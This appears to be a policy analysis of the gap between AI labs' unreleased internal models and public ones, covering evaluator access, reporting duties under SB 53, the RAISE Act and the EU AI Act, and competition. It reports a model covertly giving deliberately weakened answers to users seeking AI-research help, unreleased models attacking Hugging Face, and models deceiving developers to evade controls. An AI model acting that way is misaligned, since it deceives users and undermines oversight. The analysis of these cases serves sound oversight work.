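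*Model access for third-parties* applies this to research itself, using figures from a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote the AI 2027 scenario. The numbers below are "uplift", or how many times faster AI makes software research and development.

| Date in the forecast | Best internal model | Model 3 months behind | Model 6 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 | About 2 | About 1.5 |
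| February 2029 | 84 | 9 | 3.3 |
| May 2029 | 1,700 | 84 | 9 |

With a three-month lag, insiders start with 1.4 times the uplift of outsiders and have 20 times as much eleven months later. According to the post, the table probably overstates the gap, because outsiders will often do work that AI speeds up less than it does software. The later rows also depend on AI automating nearly all research, and the forecast could be badly wrong about how fast progress would then be.

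The forecasters behind the model have already changed their dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect an AI good enough at research to replace a company's entire human research staff at some point in 2027. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at nearly everything before 2028, while the table lists February 2029 for that milestone.

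Their main reason was METR's November estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. If that is right, a three-month lead now contains as much progress as a six-month lead did before. Liberty suggests that the lead may also sustain itself, if each unreleased model helps build the next one before competitors catch up with the last. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product, wrote in September that early access to Astra had moved some of the company's plans forward by six months. Sottiaux had a new model to promote, and "some plans" could mean a few features, but gaining six months from two or three months of access would support Liberty's suggestion.

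### How outside measurements go wrong

People outside the labs usually date a model by its release. If the deployment lag is constant, every model is dated late by the same amount, so the trend line has the right slope but sits too low. A changing lag distorts the slope as well. Suppose that Alder's internal models double their horizon every 3.6 months, and that over one year its deployment lag grows from one month to four. A year's worth of progress then reaches the public over 15 months. An outsider would calculate a doubling time of 4.5 months and wrongly conclude that Alder's progress had slowed.

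METR's chart of models' time horizons is late and incomplete. Its policy is to publish a time horizon only once a model is public, and a measurement typically takes at least one to two weeks. METR added an early version of Mythos Preview on 8 May, more than ten weeks after Anthropic's staff started using the model. METR also lacks the staff to test every model. In August the chart had no time horizons for Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, though both were already public, and METR warned readers not to treat it as a complete record of the most capable models.

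Small test budgets cause a different error. METR limits the tokens and time for each run, then checks whether the model had enough. This works well for measuring what one agent usually achieves, but a lab can run thousands of agents and keep the best result. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is about 6% in six attempts and over 99% in 500. An evaluator who made the usual six attempts would probably conclude that the model couldn't solve the problem, while a lab that made 500 would almost certainly have a solution, provided it could tell which attempt had worked. For mathematical proofs, a computer can check that.

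Testing also takes more work as horizons get longer. Having two people attempt each of 50 tasks that take 48 hours would require 4,800 hours of skilled work before any model was tested. The best models' horizons are therefore the hardest to measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, with a 95% range of 5 to 66 hours.

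Safeguards can also weaken the abilities an evaluator wants to measure. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it limited the model's help with developing advanced AI. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the model would give people who asked for such help a deliberately weakened answer without telling them. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After researchers protested, it apologised within a day and made the restriction visible.

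Few customers would have encountered the restriction, but a group measuring AI research skills would have encountered it constantly. Its results would have been too low, and it might have attributed them to the model. With a visible restriction, the evaluator at least knows that the test has failed, but that doesn't help measure the skill. A METR employee commented under *Model access for third-parties* that always being subject to Fable's safeguards would be "pretty bad" for METR's ability to measure it. Other commenters complained that the classifiers blocked harmless work, such as asking about an argument in a paper on recursive self-improvement.

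### What evaluators get to see

METR's access to Anthropic is the best documented, and its terms improved quickly in 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under the older terms. They saw only the company's internal report from August, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments.

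Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR staff would get access similar to an employee's and publish their results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six of them received company equipment, desks and access to internal tools, and that Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings. Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic argues that it can't make everything public because some information would help attackers or competitors, so it lets evaluators see more than the public does and report what they conclude.

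The first big test of this arrangement was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR committed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data. The team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and figures on training compute and staffing. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or to the unreleased models themselves. METR therefore relied heavily on Anthropic's own measurements.

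Its main public evidence is a version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained on this index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure is 1.4 when every developer's models are included. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that the company's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. METR also guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

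Readers can't check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. This disclosure is much better than none, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement about evidence that METR said had several plausible interpretations.

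A companion review shows the value of seeing the private version. In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI had greatly sped up its research, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just under two and it considered a speedup above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators. Anthropic's public statement may have been accurate, but "about two" would have been more informative.

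In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, and also thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The review came out on 5 November, 16 weeks later. At the current rate, the time horizon of the best models would have doubled in that time.

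OpenAI has given METR more traditional access, shortly before a release. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes its evaluation of GPT-5, for which OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether the test results could be misleading. METR says it received a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards. Under *Model access for third-parties*, the METR employee guessed that if a lab refused necessary access to an unannounced model, METR would complain privately and wait until the release to say so publicly, but would tell the government sooner if it could not rule out an imminent catastrophe.

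Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive or scheme against their developers, had less access. In the same discussion, a commenter said that Apollo could use Fable only with the model's strict limits on AI research in place. OpenAI and Anthropic both let security researchers apply for looser restrictions on hacking, but the commenters knew of no similar programme for AI research.

The post lists the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, among the groups that handle models before release. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reviewed GPT-5.6 in the summer. CAISI's predecessor had signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 to receive major new models before and after release, and it published joint test results with the British institute later that year. Those tests covered models the companies were about to sell. Access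 that begins just before a release doesn't show evaluators the models a lab intends to keep internal.

Evaluators studying how a model behaves may need to train it further or examine its internal workings, while those who want its help with their own research mainly need plenty of tokens. *Model access for third-parties* mostly covers the second need, and its author knew of no outside evaluator that could use the best internal models to speed up its own work. METR's staff at Anthropic can now use the company's internal tools, which may be a partial exception. An evaluator with weaker AI than the lab it examines will probably find it harder each year to keep up with the lab's output.

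Evaluators don't always disclose what access they have. Some commenters thought that an evaluator with special access should keep quiet about it, since publicity could attract hackers and lead other groups to pester the lab with requests. Others found this alarming, because readers can't judge the results if evaluators can't say what they tested. The second group has the better argument, at least for a model already on sale, because a lab can easily turn down a few extra requests.

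More access to internal models would not solve every evaluation problem. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing labs is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A model may also do well on an alignment benchmark only because it was trained to. This objection applies less to measuring the gap between internal and public models, because an evaluator with access to both could run the same software tasks on each. The comparison would be useful even if the tasks were imperfect.

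### Is the gap small after all?

Outsiders arguably worry too much about unreleased models. *Model access for third-parties* itself says that deployment lags hardly mattered before Mythos, because consecutive models were so similar that using the older one for a few weeks did little harm. In late June its author feared that Mythos-level models might be the last generation to be sold widely, but put the chance at only about 10% in the comments. One commenter doubted that labs could keep their revenue growing without selling better models. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public within weeks and the much stronger Astra in September.

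Forecasts from public data have also predicted public models reasonably well. In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. By March, after Opus 4.6, Cotra thought that guess was much too low. In November, METR reported 27 hours on newer and harder tasks, which is close to the original guess.

Internal models also didn't change the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration very much. Mowshowitz argues that they rule out the possibility, left open by the public models alone, that Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise steady trend. But they raised the estimate only from about 1.7, which Anthropic had already published with an earlier model, to 1.9. Both are well within METR's range of 1.5 to 2.8.

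Labs also reveal a lot about their unreleased models. Less than a week after Astra's launch, the Navier–Stokes proof showed that OpenAI had something better. The attack on Hugging Face exposed the hacking abilities of models that OpenAI had not announced, and employees have told Axios about their fears. Mowshowitz was surprised that METR's findings surprised anyone, since people inside the labs had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their work.

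These disclosures are better evidence that a gap exists than of its size. A lab announces the problem its agents solved and may never mention the ones they failed at, so an impressive proof could come from a model that is only somewhat better than the public one. Incident reports are less flattering, but each describes what a model did in one situation, often months after the event. Staff statements are vague about numbers, and some of the people making them have products to sell.

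The AI Futures Project's forecasters follow the labs for a living and had seen nearly all the public hints, so they are a good test of how much an attentive outsider could learn from such hints. In August 2026, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November, the speedup they now infer from METR's report. METR's estimate could still be too high. If it is about right, experts could use the public evidence to predict the next product fairly well, but they badly underestimated how fast the labs were moving.

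## What do governments learn about models that are not released?

Forecasters have to rely on what labs choose to reveal, but governments can require labs to report. Most existing reporting duties begin only when a lab gives a model to someone else. They don't apply if a lab keeps a model to itself because it lacks the chips to serve customers, even if its staff run thousands of copies every day.

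Product laws usually apply at release, but an AI model, unlike a car still in the factory, can do damage before then. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, for example, were unreleased. What a government learns about unreleased models depends on whether its rules apply to training, to internal use or only to release.

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, and its heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue for the previous calendar year.

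SB 53's most informative duty applies when a large developer deploys a new model. The developer must then publish a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, which includes giving access to a few partners unless the access is mainly for evaluation. Anthropic published its system card for Mythos Preview when it announced partner access, six weeks after its staff started using the model. If Anthropic had kept the model entirely internal, SB 53 would not have required a public report.

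Developers have a weaker duty to report on internal use. Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of the catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons such as biological ones, carrying out serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The summaries are confidential, and the law doesn't specify what they must contain.

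Large developers must also publish a safety framework that covers internal use and the security of unreleased models. The law applies to a company once it starts training a large enough model, so this duty can begin before the model exists. But the framework describes the company's procedures, so a reader may learn nothing from it about any particular model.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This requirement also covers unreleased models, but the definition of an incident is narrow. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would probably qualify only if it caused injuries or catastrophic harm, or if the model had deceived its developer to get around controls in a way that showed a much higher risk of catastrophe.

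New York's RAISE Act is similar but doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final text, which the New York State Senate (2026) printed as a bill in January, requires the same public report at release and the same confidential summaries of internal risks. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

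New York also requires large developers to register before they develop or operate a covered model in the state. The registration lists the company, its main owners and its contacts, but not its models. New York's officials can share the internal-use summaries with other government bodies. California's law lets officials share incident reports and whistleblowers' reports, but that provision doesn't mention the summaries, so it is less clear that anyone outside the Office of Emergency Services would see the summaries.

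### The European Union

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Companies can choose to sign a code of practice that details how to meet them.

Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model's training passes 10^25 operations, or after the developer learns that it will. This threshold is a tenth of California's, and the duty can arise while the model is still in training. However, it is uncertain whether the Act covers purely internal models.

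*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* sets out the argument that the EU AI Act covers models used only inside a company. The Act's duties for models begin when a company places a model on the market. But Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, treats a model as placed on the market if its developer builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for the company's own use. A lab that connects a model to its code and tools, then lets staff in an EU office work with it, has arguably placed that model on the market.

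The EU AI Act excludes systems built solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing done before a system goes into service. Neither exclusion obviously covers a model that helps a company develop its next commercial product. The argument that the Act covers such a model seems fairly strong, but it is untested and relies on a recital, which only guides how courts read a law.

The code requires a detailed Model Report, with evaluation results and a description of the model's capabilities, when a company places a model on the market. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* assumes that regulators don't get this report for internal models and mainly see the company's high-level safety framework and reports of serious incidents. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's own reading of Recital 97, because if internal use counts as placing a model on the market, the full report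 should be due as well. Depending on whether it counts, European regulators could be entitled to far more information about internal models than California is, or to very little.

### Washington's voluntary process

The US government has no comparable law. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies on 2 June to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under it, developers can ask the government whether a model they are still developing is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using classified tests of the model's hacking ability. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release the model to other trusted partners, and consult officials about who those partners should be.

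The order explicitly doesn't authorise mandatory licensing. It also has no provision for internal use, so a lab that never plans a release never reaches the 30-day period. Because the tests measure only hacking, a model that was superb at AI research but mediocre at hacking would not be covered.

The process has become less voluntary than it looks on paper. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's strongest models, and OpenAI then held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that this amounts to licensing by threat. But both interventions concerned models that were on sale or about to be.

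A later agreement does cover training. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that President Trump and executives from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the accord on 29 September. The companies agreed to monitor models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, have an internal team and an outside auditor check the controls, and report to an independent board committee. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. It may give directors better information about internal models, but the reports go to them and not to the government.

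The table shows what each set of rules requires or invites at each stage.

| Rules | Training | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Published safety framework | Confidential risk summaries, normally every three months | Public report on the model |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Registration and published framework | Confidential risk summaries, normally every three months | Public report on the model |
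| EU AI Act and code | Notice to the Commission, if the model is in scope | Safety framework, and perhaps a full Model Report | Full Model Report |
| June 2026 executive order | Optional talks about whether the model is covered | Nothing specific | Optional access up to 30 days before other partners |

### Do the laws really have these gaps?

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (January 2026) identifies three weaknesses in such rules. It is often unclear whether the rules cover internal use (scope ambiguity). They assess models at fixed points, although internal models change continuously (static compliance). And regulators can't independently find out what models exist or what they can do (information asymmetry).

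Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act defines "extensive" internal use. The paper criticizes this omission, but it matters less than the paper suggests, because the word appears in the clause about when a lab must review its risk assessments. The duty to send summaries applies to any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, however light the use. A lab could try to avoid this duty by not making an assessment, but its published framework must explain how it assesses these risks, and failing to follow that framework is a violation.

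The revenue threshold seems a bigger problem. A start-up that had raised billions of dollars and trained an extremely strong model, but sold nothing, wouldn't count as a "large" developer. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, but it wouldn't have to give California or New York summaries of internal risks. If some labs eventually stop selling their best models, as Patel expects, a revenue test could exempt the kind of company that these provisions are supposed to cover.

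Fixed reporting dates suit internal models badly, as the paper argues, but the laws are looser than it implies. Under SB 53, a developer can replace the three-month schedule with "another reasonable schedule" by informing the state in writing. In New York, the state's office has to agree to any change. At the current pace, the time horizon of a lab's best model could more than triple in six months, so an accurate summary might describe a model that staff had already stopped using.

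Under the EU code, a company must update its Model Report when a model's capabilities change materially, and the code lists more tools and more inference compute as possible causes. A lab that opened a data centre and ran ten times as much inference on an existing model might therefore have to send regulators an update, even though the weights were identical. None of the other rules covers the inference-budget gap this directly. But the company still decides whether a change is material, and a series of small changes could add up to a large one that it never reports.

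A regulator normally works out whether a law applies to a company before it demands information, checks compliance and enforces the law. To know whether a law applies to an internal model, the regulator needs to know how much compute the lab used to train it, what it can do and how staff use it. But the regulator may have no power to demand those facts until it has established that the law applies.

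The paper's clearest example is the proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would let the Department of Energy request code, training data and model weights from developers of advanced AI. Officials would first have to know which developers to ask. The bill's main penalty would also apply only when a model leaves the developer's custody, so a lab could ignore its duties for years while using a powerful model internally.

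SB 53 and the RAISE Act largely avoid the first half of this circle. Large developers must report without waiting for a request, and officials can learn from public information that OpenAI trains large models and has more than $500 million of revenue. New York's register will also help officials identify less well-known companies.

It is harder for governments to learn about the models themselves. Neither law explicitly lets the office that receives the summaries inspect a model or see the evaluations behind a summary. A truthful summary can still omit important information. For example, Anthropic's public statement in August about how much AI had sped up its research was less informative than its private one.

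Both laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. California's penalty is at most $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. New York's penalty can be up to $3 million for repeat violations. A lab would probably worry more about bad publicity, but there would be none unless somebody discovered the falsehood.

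An employee could tell the government about an unreleased model. SB 53 protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger, but only if they are responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who uses the model every day but lacks that responsibility would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, the RAISE Act has no equivalent protection.

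New York may be able to fix some of this without another law. Its registration form must contain "all the information required by the office", and the office can consider further reporting requirements when it writes its rules. The office could plausibly ask each developer to list the models its staff use and when each came into use. A separate State Senate bill would provide for third parties to verify that developers comply, though the developers would hire the verifiers.

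### One model and four governments

Suppose that Alder, the hypothetical lab, finishes a model in January 2027. Its staff start using the model in February, and Alder starts selling it in August, when new chips arrive. Alder has billions in revenue and staff in New York and Paris, and it has signed the EU code. It used more than 10^26 operations to train the model. Nothing goes badly wrong, and no outside partner gets the model before August.

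By the end of April, California would probably have received one confidential summary covering the model. It might describe the model's abilities in detail, or state in a paragraph that Alder had assessed its internal models and considered the risk low. If Alder had chosen to report every six months, California might have nothing yet. The public report would come in August.

New York officials would have much the same summary, and would also know who owned Alder and whom to call. They could send the summary to the state's attorney general or to federal agencies. If neither New York nor California shared its summary with federal agencies, the federal government might not learn even what the summaries contained.

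The European Commission would probably have known since before January that Alder was training a very large model. Alder planned to sell the model, so it would have had trouble arguing that the notification duty didn't apply. European regulators might also have had the detailed Model Report, depending on the disputed reading of Recital 97. The report would have been due in February if use by the Paris staff counted as placing the model on the market. Otherwise, Alder could wait until August.

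The federal government might know everything about the model or nothing, depending on what Alder chose to do. Alder could have asked the National Security Agency about the model during training and perhaps lent the agency a copy. It could also have waited until July, 30 days before the launch, or not taken part at all. Customers, voters and rival labs would know only what had leaked.

If the chips had arrived in March, Alder would have released the same model five months earlier, and everyone could have read its public risk report by April. Governments would have learned about the model sooner because of the chip delivery, even though it would have been no more dangerous to staff or outsiders before its release. None of these rules requires Alder to explain why it is holding a model back, so even a regulator with a good summary couldn't tell whether Alder lacked compute or feared what the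 model might do.

OpenAI's staff, for example, were using its unreleased Navier–Stokes model by early September 2026. If the model is large enough to be covered and OpenAI had assessed the risk of using it, California should have received a summary of that assessment by December under the normal schedule. OpenAI does not have to publish a report until it gives the model to a third party for something other than development or evaluation.

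### Do officials already know?

Governments may know much more than the law obliges labs to tell them. Labs want good relations with officials, and an agency may get better information by asking for it than by waiting for a quarterly form. OpenAI wrote that before launching GPT-5.6, it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, notes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation's voluntary tests focus on cyber, biological and chemical risks.

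These arrangements are useful, especially when a model is close to launch. They probably gave officials a better understanding of GPT-5.6 than any summary under SB 53 would have. But like other pre-release testing, they can miss models that a lab doesn't plan to release, and they test only a limited range of subjects. An official who wanted to know how much an internal model was accelerating AI research would learn more from Anthropic's published risk report and METR's review of it than from a test of hacking skills.

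Labs can also brief officials in secret, and some probably do. Little public evidence shows how often this happens or whether the briefings cover models that a lab doesn't plan to sell. Such briefings depend on goodwill. The Defense Department has been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February 2026, which may make the company less willing to volunteer information that officials might use against it.

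The voluntary framework is hard to judge because the government has not published it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 3 August that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that by mid-October it was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does prevent sharing, a British institute that tests models before release could lose access to them as the US government gains it.

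### When a government sees more than its public

Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of which systems a model can break into would help attackers. The California Legislature made a similar point when it exempted internal-risk reports from the state's public records law. Officials could withhold such details and still disclose how many internal models they have reviewed, or what makes a model subject to review.

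Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the hacking tests classified but making the threshold of computing power or capability public, so that developers know whether the government is reviewing them. It proposes judging the framework by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could tell what makes a model subject to it. Most of them presumably can't tell now, because the framework is unpublished.

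The Center for American Progress worries about what a president could do with this advantage. In its hypothetical examples, the government might give one political party's organisation early access as a "trusted partner" and refuse the other, or delay a company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. The Center is an advocacy group that strongly opposes Trump, and Conner wrote both its article and *The Many Open Questions*, so the two are not independent criticisms. Conner also accepts in the article that the restrictions on Mythos may have been legitimate. But the danger exists under any president, because if only the executive knows what a model can do, courts and legislators have little basis for challenging its decision to restrict that model or to choose who gets it first.

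The same officials may also benefit from keeping a model from the public. Leicht suggests that an intelligence agency might want to exploit the software flaws a model had found. That agency would then have a reason to prefer a slow release. If it asked a lab to wait, and the lab said it was only waiting for chips, the public would have no obvious way to find out about the request.

Congress could require more openness. Tech Policy Press points to the proposed Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which includes transparency rules and independent audits, and to the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and relevant committees when it receives a report of a serious incident. California must start publishing annual reports in 2027, but these need only include anonymised, aggregated information about incidents and whistleblowers'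 reports, so the public may still not learn which models the labs are using.

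## Who gains and who loses when the strongest models are scarce?

A lab is the first to gain from its own unreleased model. On 5 September 2026, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux wrote on X that Astra "was probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". In the same post, which Liberty quotes in full, Sottiaux said OpenAI would ship at its DevDay conference what it had expected to ship in the middle of 2027, which is the six-month gain mentioned earlier.

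This is plausible for some kinds of work. If a team had a year of work left on a feature when it got Astra and finished in six months, it worked twice as fast, which coding agents might well make possible. But Sottiaux was presumably describing the plans that had sped up most, and new products don't necessarily help OpenAI build a better model.

### Does a private lead grow or shrink?

A lead like this could last indefinitely or even grow if each unreleased model speeds up work on the next. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says it is handing a growing share of AI development to AI and expects this trend, "given enough compute", to lead to a system that can design its own successor without human help. It adds that this has not happened yet and is not inevitable.

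A lab can also use a private model to get more out of the chips it already has. Liberty reports that OpenAI used Astra to help program its own AI chip, Jalapeño, and that the AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as human experts' code on selected parts of some models. If whole models sped up as much, OpenAI would have more capacity to serve customers and build its next model.

But rivals learn from each other, which works against compounding. Suppose Alder has a rival, Birch, with equally good staff and as many chips. Alder's internal model doubles the speed of its research, while the best model Birch can buy makes its research 1.5 times as fast. In a year, Alder does 24 months' worth of unaided research and Birch does 18, so Alder's lead would grow by six months' worth. But Birch can copy what Alder has already done and avoid most of its failures. If repeating a result takes 70%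 of the work of finding it, Birch's 18 months' worth of work can reproduce results that would take almost 26 months' worth to find, and the lead shrinks.

With these numbers, Birch catches up if copying saves more than a quarter of the work. Birch has to save more when internal models are further ahead of public ones. In the forecast for February 2029 discussed earlier, the best internal model speeds up research 84-fold and a model three months behind ninefold, so Birch would have to save nearly 90% of the work by copying. The argument from compounding is therefore fairly weak for 2026 and much stronger for a time when AI does nearly all the research.

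Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how labs with about a tenth of the leaders' compute might keep up. Epoch AI doubts they will invent better methods than the leaders, because testing new methods takes a lot of compute and the leaders can pay more for talent. Copying has sometimes worked quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1, some with several times less training compute. But a follower that understood a new method on the first day might still need three months to train a model with it, and the leaders can copy their followers too.

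The leaders had released AlphaFold 2 and o1, so rivals knew that the methods worked and could study the results. Rivals know much less about a model that only a lab's staff use, although they can at least learn what is possible from announcements such as the Navier–Stokes proof.

So far, leads among the biggest labs have been short. Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview in late February 2026. By May, according to Leicht's *Cut Off*, OpenAI had a cybersecurity version of GPT-5.5 that was reportedly about as capable, and by September Astra was attracting Anthropic's customers. If Anthropic's private lead had been compounding quickly, OpenAI should have found it harder to catch up. But OpenAI had more compute than Anthropic and its own unreleased models, so smaller companies may have more trouble catching up.

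Developers of open models, which anyone can download, have kept up fairly well. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the best open models had been about four months behind the best closed ones on its capabilities index since January. The gap had widened only slightly since October 2025. But at the current pace, a model four months behind has less than half the leader's time horizon. If the closed models in the comparison were all publicly available, a deployment lag of three to six months would put open models seven to ten months behind the best internal ones.

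### What rivals lose when a model stays private

Epoch AI considers distillation the most promising way for a lab with little compute to keep up, and distillation doesn't take much data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, and would cost $200,000 at Fable 5's price of $50 per million. Epoch AI thinks the Chinese developer MiniMax may have collected as many as 100 billion tokens from its interactions with Anthropic's Claude.

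Distilled copies are worse than the original, especially when they are small. R1, which has 671 billion weights, scored 97.3% on a mathematics benchmark and 71.5% on a set of difficult science questions. A distilled model with 32 billion weights scored 94.3% and 62.1%, while one with 1.5 billion scored 83.9% and 33.8%. Distilled models may also do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use.

Epoch AI's rough guess is that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs by a factor of several, but less than ten. If it cut the need to a quarter, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute could compete as though it had 40%. Withholding the leader's best model mostly delays followers rather than shutting them out, because they can still distil its best public model, which is a generation older.

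It also denies them a research tool. Liberty cites a report that Meta spends billions of dollars a year on Claude, and suggests that such customers may still fall behind if their rivals' unreleased models are better than any they can buy or build.

A lab might instead sell the model but weaken it for the few customers who could use it to compete. Fable 5's short-lived hidden limits on AI research would have had roughly this effect, though Anthropic justified them by the risks of recursive self-improvement and did not mention competition. According to Willison, Anthropic planned to weaken answers by changing the user's prompt or adjusting the model, mostly in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. A rival could have got around the limits only after noticing them, which is probably why so many researchers objected to the secrecy.

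### The best model or the most chips?

OpenAI told its investors that chips would decide the competition. On 8 April 2026, the day after Anthropic announced that it would restrict Mythos, OpenAI sent them a memo with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame", and it soon leaked. Kim, who saw the memo, reports that OpenAI expected Anthropic to have 3 to 4 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026 and 7 to 8 by the end of 2027. OpenAI was planning for 30 gigawatts by 2030. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI also told investors that Amodei's caution about buying compute had come to look like "underestimating how fast demand would arrive".

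A second memo leaked within days. Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026) reports that Denise Dresser, OpenAI's revenue chief, wrote it and accused Anthropic of inflating its revenue figures. According to The Decoder, she also told staff that Anthropic had made a strategic mistake by not securing enough compute, and that this was already visible in its products. Ojha, in *The Compute Crunch*, is "skeptical of leaks that so neatly flatter the source", but agrees that Anthropic's customers were running into limits and outages.

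Ojha also quotes Amodei's reasons for caution. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and at that rate would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Amodei said that if Anthropic ordered enough compute for that much revenue and earned only $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. Anthropic's decision may therefore have been reasonable, even though it turned out badly.

Anthropic then bought capacity quickly. Pau writes in *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* that demand for its coding and office products had surprised the company. ServerNews' *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд* (2026) puts the deals at 14.8 gigawatts. That is about twice what OpenAI had predicted Anthropic would have at the end of 2027, but the capacity will arrive over several years, so the prediction could still be right. The memos were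 right that Anthropic was short of compute in the spring.

OpenAI's investor memo cited an analysis by the technology writer Ben Thompson suggesting that Anthropic might have restricted Mythos because it lacked capacity. OpenAI's own behaviour is evidence against this, because within about a month it had restricted its comparable cybersecurity model to selected partners, even though it had just told investors how much more compute it had than Anthropic.

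Among labs of roughly similar size, having a better model seems to have mattered more than having more chips. Quartz reports that Anthropic's share of American companies' spending on AI rose to 40% while OpenAI's fell from 50% to 27%, although OpenAI had more compute. Meta's AI lab had almost as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025, yet Meta reportedly became one of Anthropic's large customers. SpaceX owns both an AI lab and many chips, and Forlini reports that between May and October 2026 it agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029. A lab with an excellent model can rent chips from a company whose models are less popular more easily than that company can rent the lab's best model before its release.

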